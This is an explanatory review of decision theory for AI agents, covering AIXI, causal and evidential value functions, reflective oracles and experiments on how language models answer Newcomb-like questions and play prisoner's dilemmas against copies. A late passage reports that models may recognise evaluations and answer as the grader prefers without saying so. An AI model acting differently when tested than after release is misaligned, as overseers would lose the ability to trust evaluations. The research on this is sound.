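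In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Each of its hypotheses is a program for a universal computer that reads the agent's actions and prints the observations and rewards that follow. The hypotheses' starting weights in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of producing it with n coin flips, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less likely initially. AIXI updates the weights after every observation and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can do this exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general method can identify them.

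This set-up separates the agent from its environment. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call such models dualistic. In them, the agent can influence the world only by acting, and the world contains no other information about how the agent decides. This assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess, but not when a predictor has the agent's code.

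### What AIXI learns in Newcomb's problem

Suppose AIXI repeatedly faces a perfect act predictor, with 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque box, and has only two hypotheses left. Under the matching hypothesis, the opaque box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. Under the coin hypothesis, a fair coin decides whether it is full. If w is the weight of the matching hypothesis, one-boxing has expected reward 10w + 5(1 − w) and two-boxing has 5w + 10(1 − w), so one-boxing is better when w exceeds ½.

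If the odds of the matching hypothesis to the coin hypothesis start at 1 to 999, AIXI takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The matching hypothesis assigns this outcome probability 1 and the coin hypothesis assigns it ½, so each round doubles the odds in favor of matching. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 999, and AIXI switches to one-boxing without ever having tried it. A learner that only averages its past rewards could not make this switch.

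Ten empty boxes also fit the hypothesis that the box is always empty, and only one-boxing can test that. Suppose this hypothesis has weight 0.99 and the matching hypothesis 0.01. If the box is always empty, one-boxing once loses 5. Otherwise, the agent gains 5 in this round and in every later one by continuing to one-box. AIXI plans ahead, so it runs the test if more than 99 rounds remain.

Like the learners Kosoy described, AIXI ends up with a model in which taking one box makes the money appear. This description fits every round here, but it breaks down in other ways:

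- No program can compute AIXI's choices, so a predictor that foresees all of them cannot be a program either. A computable predictor could only extrapolate from AIXI's past choices or predict a computable approximation of AIXI.
- If the agent can look into the box before choosing, each hypothesis has to print the contents before it reads the act. The contents can then depend on earlier acts but not on the present one.
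- None of AIXI's hypotheses describes another agent that runs AIXI. Two copies with the same history always make the same move, so AIXI may come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because "the other player repeats my move" is a short program that fits every round. It would then have the right forecast and the wrong account of its opponent.

### Three ways to value a sequence of choices

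Everitt and colleagues study agents that are part of their environment. In their model, a hidden state influences both what the agent does and what it observes, and the agent has beliefs μ about its own future actions as well as about the world. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, and π the agent's plan for later steps. The value of an action is the sum, over the possible next observations e, of the probability of e times the utility of e plus the value of continuing from there. The three value functions differ in the probability they use:

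action-evidential: μ(e | h, a)

policy-evidential: μ(e | h, a, π)

causal: μ(e | h, do(a))

An action-evidential agent treats its next action as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its plans as evidence. A causal agent treats neither as evidence, though it learns from its past actions. A policy-level version of the causal value function gives the same values as the action-level version, because planned interventions carry no evidence about the present.

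One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. The opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, the other box holds $1,000, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
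| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The policy-evidential agent rates looking and then one-boxing as highly as one-boxing without looking, but it would not stick to the first plan. Once it saw the million, it would take both boxes to get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent will still want to follow later, so both evidential agents choose not to look and then take one box. The causal agent doesn't mind looking and takes both boxes.

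In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that charges it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The causal agent signs because the contract makes one-boxing its better option, which causes the predictor to fill the box. It ends up with $700,000. Both evidential agents expect to one-box anyway, so they refuse the contract and expect $990,000.

The two evidential functions give different results in a problem about toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that is assumed to make people want to pet cats. Half of all agents are infected. Falling ill has a payoff of −10, petting a kitten 1, and having a doctor cure the infection −4. Among agents who don't see the doctor, the uninfected always meet a kitten, while the infected meet one with probability 0.2 and otherwise fall ill immediately. When they meet a kitten, infected agents pet it 80% of the time and uninfected agents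 20%.

| Value function | Chance of illness without the doctor | Best value without the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | 43% | −4.29 | doctor |
| Policy-evidential | 35% | −3.55 | no doctor |
| Causal | 50% | −4.40 | doctor |

Both evidential agents would leave a kitten alone, because petting it is evidence of infection. The action-evidential agent considers this evidence only once it meets a kitten. The policy-evidential agent takes its plan not to pet kittens as evidence that it is probably healthy, so it skips the doctor to save the fee. But the plan doesn't change whether it is infected. If half of such agents are infected, those that skip the doctor lose 5 on average, more than the fee of 4. The causal agent would pet a kitten, which it expects to meet with probability 0.6, so its value is −5 + 0.6 = −4.4.

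Causal values also depend on how the modeller describes the problem. Everitt and colleagues show that if the modeller moves all uncertainty out of the hidden state and into chance events, the causal and action-evidential value functions agree. They conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer, since CDT earns less in the Newcomb variants and EDT earns less in the toxoplasmosis variants. Their causal graphs leave out the link between two agents that run the same code.

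### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian learner can be sure of learning the truth only if it gave the truth some weight from the start. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this a grain of truth. In 1993, they proved that if players in an infinitely repeated game have a grain of truth about each other's strategies and respond optimally to their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The condition is hard to meet because each player's hypotheses have to include opponents who respond optimally to their own hypotheses about that player.

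Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example in which each Bayesian player's best reply belongs to the class of strategies the players consider possible. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, every strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor is above ½, and a player is sure that its opponent will defect from round 10. Its best reply is to defect from round 9, which earns 5 instead of 3 in that round, and this strategy is also in the class. Two such players therefore either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever. This can fail if tit-for-tat is added to the class, because a player who thinks the opponent may be playing tit-for-tat may want to cooperate again after a defection, and no strategy in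 the original class does that.

AIXI's prior has no grain of truth about other AIXI agents, meaning it gives them zero probability, because it includes only computable hypotheses and AIXI is incomputable. Adding AIXI to the hypotheses doesn't help, since the best agent for the larger set is usually more complex still, so that agent falls outside the set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it took 22 years to find a non-trivial class of hypotheses that avoids this problem.

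### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Two programs that each predict the other by running it will never finish. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replace the simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can give the oracle any program M and number p to find out whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

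The random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself returns 1 with probability greater than ½, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never return 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always return 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly ½, and the rules permit a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets all these conditions at once, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which also guarantees that continuous environments have ratifiable policies.

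Their agents use the oracle to follow CDT. Suppose an agent has two actions, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. It writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. If u₀ = 0.6 and u₁ = 0.8, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. The agent asks one question and never runs its opponent, so the agents don't get stuck simulating each other.

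In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the choices match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Let y be the probability that the second player chooses heads. The first player asks the oracle whether y is greater than ½. If it is, the first player always chooses heads, so the second always chooses tails and y is 0, a contradiction. A y below ½ leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both players must therefore choose heads half the time, with the oracle supplying the randomness.

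Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some oracle leads the agents to play it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play. In the coordination game, one oracle leads both players to a and another leads both to b, where each earns half as much.

These agents defect against a copy of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 divided by 5, an agent whose copy cooperates with probability p checks whether ½ − (1 + p)/10 is greater than ½, which is never true. They also two-box in a single round against a predictor that runs their own program, because they calculate the effect of changing their own act while holding the predictor's run fixed. Fallenstein and colleagues compare the oracle's consistency conditions to self-ratification, a causal version of Jeffrey's ratifiability.

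### Learning to play against one another

These agents know their environment, including the other players' programs. Leike and colleagues study agents that have to learn it. Each agent's hypothesis class consists of all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. A weighted mixture of these environments is also in the class, and a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for it. The class therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind, which solves the grain of truth problem.

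A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know which game they are playing. In an example with matching pennies, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always chooses heads, so the first wins ⅔ of rounds and the second wins ⅓. Each player's prior assigns a very high probability to a world where departing from its routine gives a reward of 0 forever. Neither player tests this, so both repeat their routines forever, although the second could win every round by choosing the opposite of the first player's predictable move.

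Thompson sampling avoids the trap because its random draws keep the agent exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that when certain learners of this type play any computable game, the probability that each player is within ε of its best response approaches 1 over time, for any ε above zero. The players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium without knowing the game or each other's policies at the start. They may still be wrong about situations that never arise in play. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

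In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the theorem permits more than one result. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor above ½, always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is cooperating under the threat of permanent defection. If the players care almost only about the current round, they must learn to defect. Two copies that draw their hypotheses separately sometimes act differently, so AIXI's idea that its copy repeats its moves is wrong here.

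The learners in these theorems are limit-computable, meaning a program can compute successive approximations that converge to the right answer but cannot determine when one is close enough. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to more than two actions and supply a result that the 2016 paper had claimed without proof. When all the players in a repeated game are Bayesian, know the rules, and give some weight to every strategy computable with the oracle, they eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. They do not need random exploration or knowledge that the others are Bayesian.

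Both results make the strong assumption that all players consult the same oracle, which already contains a consistent account of how they will respond to one another. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge this assumption when they claim that Nash equilibria arise naturally from Bayesian reasoning. Each player also treats the others' strategies as independent of its own, so it learns nothing about a copy of itself by learning about itself.

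### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts its own future actions and takes the action that looks best given that prediction. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to the way ordinary reinforcement learning refines its value estimates step by step, and reports that Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions.

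*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that some assumptions in the original proof were unjustified. It instead has the agent take a random action a small fraction of the time, and proves that this agent gets close to optimal performance. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles for a related purpose, to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions separately from its environment. The "embedded Bayesian agents" in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) predict both together, because each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent's own actions are therefore evidence about everything else in that universe, including players that resemble it, and the agent reasons according to EDT.

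The table compares what these agents do in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy when only the current round counts.

| Agent | Assumes | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues' causal agent | a known world and a shared oracle | defects |
| Leike and colleagues' Thompson sampler | an unknown computable game and a shared oracle | learns to defect |
| Wyeth and colleagues' Bayesian player | a known game, independent opponents and a shared oracle | defects |
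| Self-AIXI | separate predictions of itself and of the environment | cooperates only if it already expects the copy's move to follow its own |
| Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agent | joint predictions, with the true universe among its hypotheses | cooperates |

Suppose the embedded agent gives weight w to universes in which the other player makes the same move, and weight 1 − w to universes in which the other player cooperates half the time regardless. It considers itself equally likely to cooperate in both kinds of universe. Its expected payoff is 3w + 1.5(1 − w) for cooperating and w + 3(1 − w) for defecting, so it cooperates if w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

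Meulemans and colleagues argue that such an agent has good reason to expect similar players. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse one program for both. If an unrelated opponent takes ten more bits to describe, its universe gets about a thousandth of the prior weight of the universe with similar agents. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of the universe.

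They also define equilibria for such agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given how similar the players really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be a best response to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about that similarity. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and they use reflective oracles to build such agents.

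The weaker guarantee matters if the copies make separate random draws. Suppose both know that their shared policy cooperates with probability 0.9. One player's act then gives no further evidence about the other's, and defecting is worth 1.9 more than cooperating. An agent that sometimes defects at random can learn that defecting is better, because its copy usually cooperates in those rounds. An agent that never defects never tests its belief that the copy would defect too, so it can keep cooperating even if that belief is false.

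Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as a theoretical model for AI agents built on foundation models, which also predict actions and observations together. But they note that developers typically use the pretrained model only to initialise a policy and then apply model-free reinforcement learning, which improves the policy on past data instead of using the model's predictions of the future.

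## What language models do in Newcomb-like problems

Language model developers choose the training text and which answers to reward, but they don't normally choose a decision theory for the model, so researchers have to find out how it chooses by asking it questions or having it play games. The results matter in practice because two AI agents that meet may well run on the same model, which makes each agent's choice evidence about the other's.

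### Questions about theories and questions about preferences

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a set of handwritten multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. The questions involve faithful predictions of the model's behaviour, or games against copies and near copies of it. Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of them, and Emery Cooper independently checked every answer. There are 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which do not.

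A capability question might ask which act EDT recommends when the predictor is right 60% of the time, and even a committed two-boxer should answer that it recommends one-boxing. An attitude question asks which act the model itself recommends.

Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the results. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly, making about eight mistakes. The strongest models can therefore identify what each theory recommends, and when one of them one-boxes, a misunderstanding of the argument for two-boxing is unlikely to be the reason. A weaker model's attitudes are harder to interpret because some of its answers may be mistakes.

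More capable models also tend to give more evidential answers. Oesterheld, Cooper and three others released an earlier set of such questions in 2024, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* credits their work with first establishing this trend. Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it tested Claude Opus 4.7.

### Evidential or something close to it

It is less clear that the trend is towards EDT in particular. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about the model, points out that Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. Claude Mythos got nearly all the capability questions right but was not close to choosing every EDT answer. The commentary suggests that better models are moving towards something else, such as functional decision theory, which a test designed to separate EDT from CDT can only partly detect.

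The dataset's creators replied that EDT and functional decision theory almost always agree on their questions, so the trend is equally compatible with both. The exceptions include the termite blackmail, counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. An EDT agent that has already reached town gains nothing by paying, whereas an agent that chooses its policy pays. The creators plan to add more questions of this type and measure the difference separately.

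Cooper then went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Leaving aside questions with confounded answers, there were 17:

| What separates the theories on the question | Questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing: EDT and functional decision theory recommend the same answer | 13 |
| EDT takes account of what the agent has learned, and the policy-level theories do not | 2 |
| The question mentions EDT by name | 1 |
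| Unclear | 1 |

Functional decision theory can therefore explain very few of the departures from EDT. In one of the 13 questions, a disguised smoking lesion, both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking if one accepts the tickle defence, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining.

Cooper calls another 16 questions confounded because a model's answers to them depend on more than its decision theory. In one of them, Alice is programming an AI agent with the help of an assistant, which notices that the learning method will make the agent act more in line with CDT than with EDT. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered no in all four runs. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could also think that no warning is necessary. These questions probably lowered the EDT score in Anthropic's chart.

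The wording of a puzzle may also affect the answer because models have read so much about the famous ones. In an informal test, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that the major models all one-boxed, smoked in the smoking lesion, and answered one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which concerns a person who wakes once or twice without remembering it. Opus 4.7 failed to choose smoking in the disguised version of the smoking lesion. A model may have learned the standard answer to a puzzle without being able to apply the reasoning elsewhere, although one question is thin evidence for this. The test's author calls it an exploration and would have liked to run it thousands of times. DTBench reduces the problem of familiarity by using mostly original questions, but it cannot remove it because the training text also contains the arguments for each theory.

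### Telling a model how similar the other player is

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested choices instead of opinions by having nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the model a similarity score between 0% and 100% for the two players, at first without explaining how it was measured. The researchers sampled each decision ten times. They also ran one prompt that did not mention similarity and another that said the score was unavailable.

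Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | none at first, then a sharp switch to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | none at first, then a gradual rise to always cooperating |
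| Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from never to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | none at any score |
| GPT-4o | mixes both moves at every score, with a slow rise |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning suggests this is because many treated the score x as the probability that the other player would make the same move. They then had to assume what the other player would do otherwise. Take payoffs of 3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator.

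If the other player would otherwise defect, which was the most common assumption, cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when x is above 50%. If the other player would otherwise make the opposite move, cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − 2x, so cooperating is better when x is above 75%. The scores went up in steps of ten, so a model would switch to cooperating at 60% under the first assumption and at 80% under the second.

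GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence, as CDT does. It defected even when it was told the similarity was 100%.

The researchers used another language model to search the models' reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The player's own payoff was an important consideration for every model in every setting. The argument that similar players will reach the same conclusion became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. Concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The models therefore seem to have cooperated on the evidential argument that doing so would increase their own payoff, rather than out of generosity.

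### How stable the effect is

Changing the payoffs shifted the models' choices in the direction the similarity calculation predicts, and models that reasoned for longer followed the calculation more closely. Other changes had effects the calculation does not predict. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable.

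The researchers also used four other games. In the public goods game, in which several players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool, similarity rarely led the models to cooperate. The researchers' theory implies that a similarity above ½ is enough for cooperation in this game, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. The models therefore cooperated less than the theory predicts when they had more than one partner. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player also cooperates, and in chicken, where the worst outcome is that neither player gives way, the similarity score mattered mostly when it was low. The last game was the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by claiming slightly less money than the other.

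Claude Haiku 4.5's drop to zero cooperation at high scores also disappeared when the prompt named a test as the supposed source of the score. Its cooperation then rose steadily with the score and was generally high at scores of 60% and above. With ten samples, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the original fall from 70% to zero is probably real, but it seems to have been specific to one prompt.

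### Similarity in what?

A high similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence of how the other player will choose in this game. To test whether models take this into account, the researchers told them that the score came from one of ten sources. Seven were existing benchmarks on subjects such as expert knowledge, moral dilemmas, personality and Newcomb-like problems. One was a set of prisoner's dilemmas with similarity scores, which should be highly relevant. The last two compared random coin tosses or die rolls, which are irrelevant.

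The source of the similarity score made little difference, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider it. Gemini and Claude cooperated based on similar coin tosses. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random sequences as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. The researchers compare this to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. An EDT agent would ignore the coin tosses because they carry no information about the other player's choice. The models' cooperation therefore resembles EDT only when the prompt supplies a meaningful score.

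The researchers then replaced the invented scores with measured ones. They gave the five models 150 questions from each of four benchmarks and calculated how often two models agreed. In a second method, one model read another's answers, reasoning, or both, and judged how similar the two models were without seeing its own answers. Most scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was the agreement rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that the models often answered differently. Judges who read the reasoning still considered the other model substantially similar.

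The five models then played each other, knowing only the score. The reported payoffs imply that mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. The table shows the players' average gain over mutual defection as a share of the difference between the two.

| Source of the score | Agreement rate | Judge sees answers and reasoning | Judge sees answers only | Judge sees reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
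| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% | 71% | 62% |
| Personality traits | 71% | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% | 41% | 57% |

Of the four subjects, Newcomb-like problems are the most relevant to the game, but agreement on them led to much less cooperation than agreement on moral choices or personality. A developer who wanted more cooperation could get it by measuring agreement on one of those two subjects instead.

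The averages also don't show which models gain. Suppose GPT 5.4 mini defects against everyone, as it did with the invented scores, and the other four models always cooperate. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average over all pairings, including each model with itself, is 1.8, which matches the 80% in the table. GPT 5.4 mini would then earn 2.6 on average and the others 1.6 each. A high score indicates to the cooperators that the players are alike, but GPT 5.4 mini differs from the others in whether it cooperates.

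Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the models expected the other player to share their reasoning, not on whether it was the same model. Knowing whether the other player will reach the same conclusion is more useful than knowing whether it is the same model, but a player in a real interaction would still need a reason to believe it.

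### Training that changes the answers

Training for an unrelated purpose can change a model's decision-theoretic attitudes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to prefer a modest, safe payment to a gamble on a much larger one, because people could then afford to pay a misaligned model to cooperate. They put a description of such a character in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy, without the description, to answer as the first would. The training situations were open-ended decisions about matters such as personal finance and charity.

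They did this with two Qwen and two Gemma models, using twelve versions of the description, and tested the resulting models on DTBench. Agreement with EDT fell somewhat in all four models, and agreement with CDT rose in three. On an older set of questions about Newcomb's problem, one-boxing changed modestly. The largest unintended change was a stronger preference for immediate reward, which appeared in all four models. Dhoot and colleagues describe decision-theoretic attitudes as largely unchanged, though the small shift towards CDT was consistent in direction.

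They think this direction suits their purpose. An EDT agent may treat its choice as evidence about what many copies facing similar gambles will choose. If the gambles are independent, wins and losses tend to even out across the copies, so the agent may become willing to gamble, depending on what it values. Their target agent prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100, because the gamble is worth only about $38 to it. Suppose 100 copies will all choose alike. If the agent applies the same utility function to their total winnings, the gambles together are worth about $3,800 and the sure payments $4,000, so it still refuses to gamble. If the copies pool their winnings and each cares only about its equal share, the gamble is worth about $49.90 per copy, so the agent accepts.

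*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning in games against a twin made Kimi K2.6 favour CDT more. Kimi K2.6 is one of the models that switched sharply to cooperation at high similarity scores. The post presents the result as an initial demonstration and calls for measurements in more realistic settings and research on ways to prevent the effect. The trained model was also slightly more dismissive of LessWrong, an internet forum whose users typically favour one-boxing, when a question about CDT mentioned their view. This change did not seem to carry over to other contexts.

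### From answers to acts

No predictor acts on a model's answer to a DTBench question, and a model that recommends one-boxing gives up nothing. The similarity games are closer to a real choice because the other player's move does depend on a model's decision, but neither model receives the payoffs described in the prompt.

Preferences that show up in one format may also vanish in another. Dhoot and colleagues tested this for risk. Some of their comparison models had trained directly on multiple-choice questions about gambles. When asked to allocate a budget freely instead of choosing from a list, these models often put the whole budget on the gamble. Other tests hid the decision inside a longer piece of work or required the model to act through a software tool. Across the four changed formats that tested for excessive risk-taking, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice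 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for the comparison models. Among the Gemma models, the comparison models did as well or better. The same format changes could show whether a model that recommends one-boxing also one-boxes when the choice is a step in a task.

Two runs of the same language model usually share a policy but not their random draws, so even identical players can make different moves. If each cooperates with probability 0.7, their moves match only 58% of the time. A similarity score of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that their moves will match, though models that cooperate at that score assume they will.

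A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the report released with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calls the rates at which the model is aware of evaluation and reasons about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized". Newcomb's problem is easy to recognise because it rarely comes up outside philosophy. A model that recognises it may give the answer it expects the grader to prefer, and its written reasoning may not mention this. The similarity researchers relied on written reasoning to explain why models cooperated, so their explanation is less certain than the cooperation rates. They also warn that publishing tests with fabricated scores may make later tests less valid, because future models may learn about the published ones.

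Whether a model recognizes a test matters more here than in an ordinary exam because the test is itself a Newcomb-like problem. Developers run a model on test cases to predict how it will behave after release, and they use that prediction to decide whether to release it. A model that reasons about policies could treat its test answer as determining what the developers expect. A model that reasons causally and is sure it is being tested has no reason to give the answer it would give after release.

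## What the training algorithm predicts about a system's decision theory

A system's decision rule is distinct from the rule its learning algorithm uses to adjust it. REINFORCE compares acts while holding the environment's response fixed, much as CDT does. But the network it adjusts may reason about copies of itself, and REINFORCE changes that reasoning only where it affects reward. Proofs about learning algorithms can therefore rule out some choices a system might settle on in the situations it trained on. Predicting its choices elsewhere also requires knowing how it arrived at the choices it learned. Four views of how much the algorithm determines a system's decision theory lead to different predictions.

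### Training keeps the policies that earn most

Training on reward should favor systems that get more of it. Against a policy predictor with boxes of 5 and 10, a one-boxer gets 10 and a two-boxer gets 5. Training should therefore produce systems that appear to follow evidential decision theory, or that choose whole policies. Oesterheld's note on the law of effect supports this for learners that average their rewards, and Kosoy and Finnveden expected one-boxing from reinforcement learning more generally. In his paper on overseers, Oesterheld adds that reinforcement learning algorithms usually choose policies, because evaluating an action often requires knowing how the agent will act in later situations.

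The argument works if the predictor foresees each act or if training compares whole policies. It fails if training credits each sampled answer separately. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows this with an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 each, two defectors got 0, and a lone defector got 2 while the cooperator lost 1. With these payoffs, a model that cooperates with probability p has an expected payoff of p, so it does best by always cooperating. In some versions, the lone defector got 10 instead.

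The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. If 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, the cooperators score 0.47 and the defectors 1.6. The group averages 0.75, so the update makes defection more likely. Training converged after 70 steps, and the average reward fell.

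In the discussion of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, one commenter took the falling reward to mean that the algorithm was broken. A reply compared the fall to chess, where a program that trains against itself may win less often as it improves, if better players draw more. The trained Kimi would likewise earn more than the original against any fixed opponent.

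Competition between finished models could still favour cooperators, even if training pushes each model towards defection. Another commenter imagines several model families, where the families whose copies do best together spread. With the payoffs above, a model that cooperates 90% of the time earns 0.9 and one that cooperates 10% of the time earns 0.1. But training needed only 70 steps here, and developers choose between finished models far less often than training updates a model, so the pressure towards defection is probably stronger unless developers also test for cooperation.

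### Training credits single acts

A learner that keeps exploring and assigns credit to individual actions comes to favour the action that is best with everything else held fixed, so the trained system should appear to follow causal decision theory (CDT). Bell and colleagues proved a version of this for value-based learners. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Oesterheld and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that language models trained in Newcomb-like environments might become broadly inclined towards CDT. Alex Mallen argued in 2026 that this is likely for models that seek reward.

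The Kimi experiment tested whether the effect spreads beyond the training games. The 32 training prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory". One described two market stalls setting prices, and another asked for a favourite animal and based the reward on the first letter of its name. Kimi still reliably recognised the game. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Of the 24, only 3 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts and 3 were abstract.

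The spread was partial, however, and about two thirds of the answers that had agreed only with EDT did not change. In one question, Kimi was told that LessWrong users favour one-boxing by nine to one and asked to choose between the two theories. It chose CDT 12% of the time before training and 25% afterwards.

Kimi's views also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it never agreed, before or after training. In its written reasoning, it came to accept the case for cooperation. A model with one settled decision theory would have answered both questions the same way.

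Defecting against a copy is also weak evidence of CDT, because an evidential agent may defect too. Suppose an evidential agent considers every probability of its own cooperation equally plausible. Its copy then cooperates with probability ⅔ if the agent cooperates and ⅓ if it defects. The expected payoff is 2 × ⅔ − 1 = 0.33 for cooperating and 2 × ⅓ = 0.67 for defecting, so the agent defects. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if the agent's uncertainty about its probability of cooperating accounts for more than half of the variance in its act. In the comments, one reader argued that PPO produces EDT agents that defect because they know their own inclinations, while another called the same agents causal. Since they agreed about the behaviour, their disagreement was mostly about the label.

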